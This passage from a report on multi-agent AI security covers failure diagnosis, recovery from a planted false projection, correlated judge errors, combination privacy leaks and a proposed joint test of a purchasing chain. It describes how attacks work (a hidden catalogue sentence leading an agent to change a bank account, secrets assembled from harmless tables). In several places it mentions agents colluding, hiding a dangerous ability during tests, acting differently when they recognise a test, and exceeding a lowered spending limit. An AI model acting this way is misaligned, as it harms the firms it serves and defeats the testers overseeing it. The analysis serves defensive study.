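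Another benchmark, AFTraj, includes both injected and natural failures. The word classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Both scored 50.3% overall. The two kinds of failure came largely from different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a careful attacker would make the altered projection read like any other, so a method that relies on suspicious wording would probably miss it. Detecting the change requires comparing the projection with the order data in step 1.

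Results also depend on the scoring rule. On a third benchmark, Aegis, the task is to name all the faulty agents in a conversation. On a measure that gives partial credit, blaming every agent scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

### Missing inputs and disagreement between experts

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues judge that in at least 21% of its cases, nobody could reliably identify the cause from these outputs. When they removed the inputs and system descriptions from their own full records, step accuracy fell from 30% to 17%, and agent accuracy from 66% to 54%. They consider output-only records of limited practical value to developers, who can usually see the full record. But a firm investigating another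 firm's agent usually has only the outputs, as the trading firm does unless the reporting firm discloses its records.

Experts can disagree about what caused a failure even when they have full records. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step that helped cause a failure in 289 runs. They differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. One might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept a calculation in code. The paper argues that models look bad at diagnosis mainly because benchmarks accept only one answer. When the researchers asked models the same question several times, the range of answers closely matched the experts'.

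*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports much closer agreement on 486 failures in customer-service and programming tasks. At least two of three annotators chose the same critical step in 98.2% of the customer-service runs and 91.9% of the programming runs. These annotators had to choose one critical error, and customer-service agents follow a written policy, which leaves less room for opinion about what they should have done. So the disagreement that In and colleagues found depends on the task and the question asked. Their remedy, which is to rank the steps by the share of experts who blame them and repair the ones everybody blames first, is useful whether or not experts agree closely.

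This kind of diagnosis identifies which step caused the failure. Whether an operator is legally responsible is a separate question that depends on the contract, the applicable law and how much care each firm took. The reporting firm might have to pay for the €300,000 loss because it failed to secure its agent, or it might have excluded liability for projections. A court could also find that the trading firm should have checked the figure before buying so many shares. A replay can provide evidence for such a case, but it does not establish what the firms owed each other. Agents cannot pay damages, so any liability falls on the firms or people behind them.

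### Repairing what the failure left behind

Suppose the reporting firm repairs its financial agent and the trading firm stops accepting the agent's projections. The false figure cannot enter again, but the trading firm may already have stored or acted on it in several places.

| What remains | Repair | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A memory note: "This company is growing by 6%" | Correct or delete it | Search the memory for the claim in other words |
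| A summary that combines this projection with eleven others | Write it again with the correct figure | Compare the conclusions that depend on it |
| A password that the compromised agent could read | Cancel it and issue a new one | Confirm that the old one no longer works |
| A second agent, started to buy more shares if the price falls | Stop it and cancel its open orders | Confirm that no orders or further agents remain |
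| The shares | Sell them or accept the risk | None, because the firm cannot undo the purchase |

Yang and colleagues distinguish containment, which stops a compromise from spreading, from recovery. To recover, an operator has to find everything that descends from the compromise, revoke any authority it passed on, repair the stored data and confirm that the protected property holds again. The order of the repairs matters. If the trading firm cleans its memory before stopping the second agent, that agent may write the false figure back.

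The search starts at the altered projection and follows the links in the provenance graph forward. The more links it has to follow, the more likely it is that one is missing. If the graph contains 95% of the true links and the gaps occur independently, the firm will find a note copied from the projection 95% of the time. It will find a copy of a copy of that note, which is three links from the projection, only 86% of the time (0.95³).

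The trading firm could instead restore all memory to its state before the projection arrived. This removes every stored copy, even those the graph missed, but it also deletes everything else the agents have learned since. If the firm discovers the fraud after six weeks, it loses six weeks of legitimate notes. It could then add back only the notes whose sources it can trace, which limits the loss but takes more work. Neither approach recovers data that the firm has already sent to others.

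The final check needs a precise condition to test, such as "no purchase depends on the altered projection". The firm can ask the repaired agent for decisions about this company and compare them with those of a fresh agent that was never given the false figure. These tests should use requests that would have made the agent retrieve the bad note, because it can answer unrelated questions correctly while the note is still in its memory.

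When data have crossed between firms, recovery also requires notices like those in a product recall. The reporting firm has to tell the trading firm which projection was false, and the trading firm has to tell anyone who received its summaries. The reporting firm may hesitate because sending a notice means admitting an error. The notice also has to identify the exact message so that recipients can find what their agents derived from it.

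There is little evidence on how well these methods work. Yang and colleagues found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention and containment, and Wang and colleagues list evaluating recovery as an open challenge. Some defences repair part of the damage. DynaTrust, for example, replaces an isolated agent, but its tests did not measure whether false claims remained in the other agents' memories.

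Deng and colleagues tested whether a diagnosis helps with later work. They gave DeFA's findings to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for agents. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's usual process. This suggests that better diagnoses can help prevent repeated mistakes, but the experiment did not involve cleaning up a compromised system. To test that directly, researchers could plant a known false claim, let agents copy and summarise it, and then measure how many copies the repair found, how much legitimate data it destroyed and how often the claim came back.

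## Testing whole systems made of individually checked agents

Suppose five firms' agents work on one order, and each firm has tested its own agent and found that it fails in 1% of runs. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, because each agent adds another chance for something to go wrong. The figure would be 1% if the failures always coincided and 5% if they never did.

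The agents' individual failures therefore cannot add up to a failure rate of 10%. Either the agents fail more often together than they did alone, or some orders fail even though every agent would pass its own test.

### What interaction contributes to a failure

Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play in a security failure. Each needs a different comparison:

| Role of interaction | Example in the purchase | Comparison |
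|---|---|---|
| Inherited: the failure is much the same without interaction | The carrier's agent misreads a tariff | Run the carrier's agent alone on the same request |
| Amplified: interaction makes the failure more likely or more harmful | A sentence hidden in a catalogue misleads the broker's agent, whose reply then leads the manufacturer's payment agent to change a bank account | Run the attack on the broker's agent alone and on the whole chain, and compare how often it works and what it reaches |
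| Created by combination: the failure appears only when agents or steps come together | The broker reveals a total price and the carrier reveals its freight charge, which together disclose the price of the parts | Test each answer alone, then both together |
| Defined only between agents | The broker's and the carrier's agents collude to keep the price high | Keep both agents and vary the connection between them, for example by blocking messages that the order does not need |

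A single agent cannot collude, so removing one of the agents would leave no collusion to measure. For the other roles, the tester can remove the interaction and see whether the failure persists, shrinks or disappears.

A fair comparison is difficult because several things tend to change at once. If a tester replaces the three agents with one, that agent also gets all three firms' tools and data. It might fail more often because it has more access, which would hide any harm the interaction caused. Yang and colleagues recommend changing one feature at a time where possible and reporting any others that changed with it. They also note that interaction can reduce risk, as when one agent catches another's mistake.

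Few security evaluations of multi-agent systems include a comparison that can show whether having several agents makes an attack worse. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main purpose is to evaluate the security of these systems. Of these, 21 study failures that could also affect a single agent, but only six run a single agent for comparison. In 36 works, including some of the 21, at least one failure has no meaningful single-agent version, and 12 of the 36 vary the relation between the agents instead. The remaining works can show only that an attack succeeds against several agents.

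### An experiment on harmless answers that reveal a secret

In controlled experiments, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, created failures that came from combining agents. They gave each agent a table that was harmless by itself. In one example, the tables matched customer numbers to names, customer numbers to purchases, and products to health conditions in insurance claims. By questioning all the agents, an attacker's agent could work out that John, who had no diagnosed heart condition, was monitoring himself for heart problems.

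The 119 scenarios also included harmless combinations that the agents should have allowed. Patil and colleagues compared three defences, using Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 as the defending models:

| Defence | Sensitive questions blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reasons step by step before answering | 31–39% for Qwen and Gemini | 64–76% |
| The agent also estimates what the questioner already knows and wants | 89–97% | 53–62% |
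| The agents pool their records of the conversation and vote, and any one of them can block an answer | 86–90% | 66–70% |

With step-by-step reasoning alone, the attacker learned the secret in over 60% of the sensitive cases. No single table held enough information to reveal it, so the leak must have come from combining them. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence than a successful attack on a group of agents without a comparison.

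Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan of what to ask each agent, to approximate the most that an attacker with perfect planning could learn. A real attacker would have to find the plan, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of how often such leaks happen in practice. However, the attacking agent ran on Qwen3-32B, and a stronger model might carry out the same plan more reliably.

The voting defence preserved more useful work than guessing the questioner's aims, but it would be harder to use between firms. The agents shared the attacker's questions and their own answers, though not their tables, and separate firms may be unwilling to share even that much. Checking each answer separately is easier to arrange but does little against leaks that come from combining answers. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes such leaks as the outcome that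 these checks address least.

### Agents that make the same mistakes

The manufacturer might ask three agents whether a part comes from an approved maker and accept the majority answer. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time.

Now suppose all three agents consult the same supplier database, which is wrong about 8% of parts, and each agent's own mistakes bring its total error rate to 10%. The majority is then wrong 8.1% of the time, so voting reduces errors only slightly. Testing each agent separately would show the same 10% error rate in both cases.

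Yang and colleagues call this a loss of independence. Agents can lose independence by colluding, or just by sharing a model, prompt, search tool or false source. The usual argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, if each member is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) explains that language models' errors are often not independent because the models share training data, respond to the same prompt and influence each other in discussion.

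Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the problem in ten language models that acted as judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together. The ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for the effective number of judges gives the same result:

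n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, or about 4.8. Even a thousand judges with the same average correlation would therefore be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

Buying models from different companies does not reliably solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger correlations among the accurate frontier models they tested, including those from different providers. In up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, one system looked significantly better only if they ignored the judges' shared errors.

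*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in 15 models that answered multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Comparing voting with the best model is somewhat unfair to voting, because a user would not know in advance which model was best, and weaker models had an equal vote. The 87% agreement on wrong options is more direct evidence that the models share mistakes.

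Asking one model repeatedly has the same weakness. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) compared repeated runs with a calculation that treated the votes as independent and every question as equally hard. In four tests on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the runs reached a wrong consensus 42–60% of the time. The calculation predicted at most 0.6% in three of the tests and 8.8% in the fourth. Part of the reason is that a hard question can mislead most of the runs at once, so their agreement is weak evidence on hard questions, where the user most needs help.

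The manufacturer can look for shared errors by asking its three agents questions with known answers. It should record each agent's accuracy and which wrong answers the agents share. If the errors coincide, it can give the agents separate databases, then separate models, and see which change makes their errors less alike.

### When isolated agents communicate

Agents can also lose their independence if they communicate without the tester's knowledge. For example, a tester might run 1,000 agents that are meant to be isolated but share a temporary folder. If one agent saves a wrong answer there, the others might read it and repeat it.

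Such a gap would be a statistical problem as well as a security one, because the tester could no longer treat the results as 1,000 independent observations. The test environment therefore needs its own check for unexpected communication, in addition to the settings meant to prevent it.

### What the 44 evaluations leave unknown

In 42 of the 44 works that Yang and colleagues audited, the same agents take part from start to finish. The other two let agents start a limited number of new agents, but one administrator controls them all. So none of the works tests what happens when an unfamiliar broker's agent joins an order, takes over part of the work and later loses its access.

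This means that the manufacturer, when dealing with other firms, cannot look up how often a new agent gets more authority than it should, how the other agents' trust in it changes during an order, or whether they stop accepting its requests once its access ends. It can infer little about these from a low failure rate in a closed group, because the tester decides which agents belong to the group and which to trust before the test begins.

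The evaluations also give little information about causes. Twenty works record full traces, another 20 record each agent's messages or actions, and the remaining four record only results. Only one of the works with full traces, Agent-BOM, reports an explicit graph of which events depended on which. Without such a graph, a full trace might show that the buying agent saved a note and the payment agent later sent money, but not whether the payment relied on the note.

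The studies' results are also hard to compare. Thirteen works calculate an "attack success rate", but they count different things. Suppose an attacker sends ten messages during an order and each has an independent 10% chance of working. The success rate is 10% per message but about 65% per order, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. Other researchers may also struggle to repeat the tests, because only 32 of the 44 works report which models they used and only 18 give the exact number of agents.

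The audit covers only works that are mainly about evaluation, so its counts may miss useful comparisons in papers that propose an attack or a defence. Still, a firm comparing products would normally use benchmarks, and these offer almost no evidence about agents that join and leave across company boundaries.

### A comparison of 16 security frameworks

A firm without suitable test results might rely on a security framework, a published set of risks and recommended protections. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scores 16 frameworks on how well they cover 193 threats in nine categories. It uses a three-point scale and treats an average of 2 as the minimum acceptable score.

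The lowest averages were 1.231 for non-determinism, meaning that agents may behave differently each time, and 1.340 for data leakage. The Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, had the highest overall score, 65.3%, and also scored highest on guidance for designing systems. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) scored highest on guidance for developing and operating them. Five threats were not covered by any framework.

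These scores depend heavily on the list of threats. Nguyen and colleagues wrote an 86-chapter description of multi-agent systems and used a generative AI model to propose about 1,700 candidate threats from it. One professional with a certificate from the chip maker Nvidia carried out the initial expert review. The planned literature search for each threat was still under way when the paper appeared, so a threat could be on the list without any evidence that it had occurred or could occur.

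Many of the listed threats also have little to do with agents influencing each other. For example, an attacker who changes a shared health-check setting could make every agent in a fleet run badly, but the same attack would work on any group of programs with shared settings. By Yang and colleagues' distinction, someone would have to compare the agents alone and together before calling this a failure of interaction.

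The abstract's claim that no framework covers the majority of any category is also hard to reconcile with OWASP's overall coverage of 65.3%. Both might be true if the percentage is an average score divided by 3, because 65.3% would then correspond to an average of 1.96, just below the minimum of 2. The scores measure how well documents address threats, not whether firms that follow them suffer fewer failures, so they are more useful for finding topics that a framework omits than for choosing the safest framework.

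### The Australian report's open problems

Even a framework that covered every threat would not enable the manufacturer to test the broker's agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, therefore considers who can apply each protection. It distinguishes between systems that one organisation governs, federated systems in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open systems in which agents meet without any shared authority.

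The purchase would be federated if the three firms belonged to a marketplace with common rules. It would be open if the manufacturer's agent found an unknown broker on the internet and dealt with it directly.

For federated settings, the report names two open problems:

- *Incompatible standards.* Vendors may adopt different standards or implement the same one differently, which prevents their agents from using shared infrastructure.
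- *Joint testing.* No firm can test the whole system alone, because the other firms' agents are closed to it. Researchers still need to develop test environments in which independently owned agents can interact over long periods.

Open settings add problems that no single firm or marketplace can solve:

- Agents have no widely trusted issuer of identities, and nobody can reliably notify everyone when an identity is no longer valid.
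- Reputation systems need to resist false identities. They also need to encourage negative reports, because language models that summarise agents' reputations tend to give praise too much weight.
- Nobody has the means or clear legal authority to stop a failure that is spreading across several platforms.
- Nobody is in a position to observe a whole population of agents and detect when a few of them are gaining too much influence.
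- Agents may gradually adopt ways of communicating that people cannot read.

Reid and colleagues add that tests in open settings become outdated as the other agents change. For example, a booking agent might pass a test against a handful of competitors and six months later face dozens that use different strategies. It is also hard to prove through testing that another firm's agent lacks a dangerous ability. One example is enough to show that an agent has the ability, but an agent with a reason to hide it may not use it during the test.

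The report draws on existing research and consultation with industry, and does not test the protections it proposes. According to the report, agents have not been observed taking control of shared infrastructure at scale. Its case for joint testing is stronger because it rests on the firms' lack of access to each other's agents and does not depend on the more speculative risks materialising.

### A joint test of the purchasing chain

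The manufacturer, the broker and the carrier could test their agents together in an environment run by a neutral operator, with invented prices and no real payments. Before the test, they would agree on what counts as a failure:

- a payment above the current limit
- a confidential price that reaches a firm without permission to see it
- a delivery promise that the carrier's quote does not support
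- an action that the other agents accept from an agent whose access has ended.

They would also count completed orders, because agents could avoid all these failures by doing nothing. The test would vary three factors:

| Factor | Starting condition | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The same three agents throughout | A new broker's agent takes over after the carrier has given its quote, and the old one loses its access |
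| Model version | The versions that each firm tested alone | The broker replaces the model behind its agent but leaves its Agent Card unchanged |
| Log access | Investigators see only the manufacturer's log | They also see selected lines from the other firms' logs, or all three logs in full |

Each of the four combinations of membership and model version needs its own runs. Varying log access needs no extra runs, because separate groups of investigators can examine the same orders with different records. The firms need about 435 orders per combination, or about 1,740 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level.

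They would need more orders to find out whether the two changes are especially harmful together. Suppose each change alone raises the failure rate from 5% to 10%, but both together raise it to 20%, rather than the 15% expected if their effects simply added up. Detecting that five-point difference would take roughly 1,200 orders per combination.

Some orders should include planted problems, so that the firms know the true cause. One could come from an example by Reid and colleagues, in which a buying agent checks its $20,000 spending limit only at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days. Its operator lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation, but the agent still agrees to a price above the new limit. For another order, the firms could put a false entry in a supplier list that both brokers' agents use, then repeat the order with separate lists to see whether the two agents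 still make the same mistake.

The firms would also run comparisons to separate the different ways interaction can contribute to a failure. They could run each agent alone on the recorded messages from a failed order. If the carrier's agent still misreads the tariff, the chain did not cause the mistake. To look for leaks by combination, they would release the total price and the freight charge separately and then together. To look for collusion, they would keep the broker's and the carrier's agents but replace their free-text messages with a fixed form for prices and dates.

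The firms would measure how often investigators traced a planted problem to the right agent and step at each level of log access. If a few selected lines worked almost as well as the full logs, the broker could reasonably keep its prompts private. If investigators succeeded only with all three logs, the contract should give an outside auditor access to them. After each change of broker, the firms should also check that no other agent still relies on authority or stored notes from the old broker, since ending that broker's access does not fix what it left behind.

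A good result would apply only to the tested versions and conditions, so the firms would have to repeat at least part of the test when one of them changed its model, tools or instructions. An agent that recognised the test might also behave differently when handling real orders.

If the broker refuses to take part, the manufacturer can build several imitation brokers and test its agent against them. Reid and colleagues warn that this is less realistic, because the results depend on the manufacturer's guesses about how other firms' agents work. The imitations should at least have conflicting goals, such as maximising their own profit or hiding a shortage of stock. Testing against copies of its own agent with the same goal would give the manufacturer little chance to discover deceptive bargaining or collusion.
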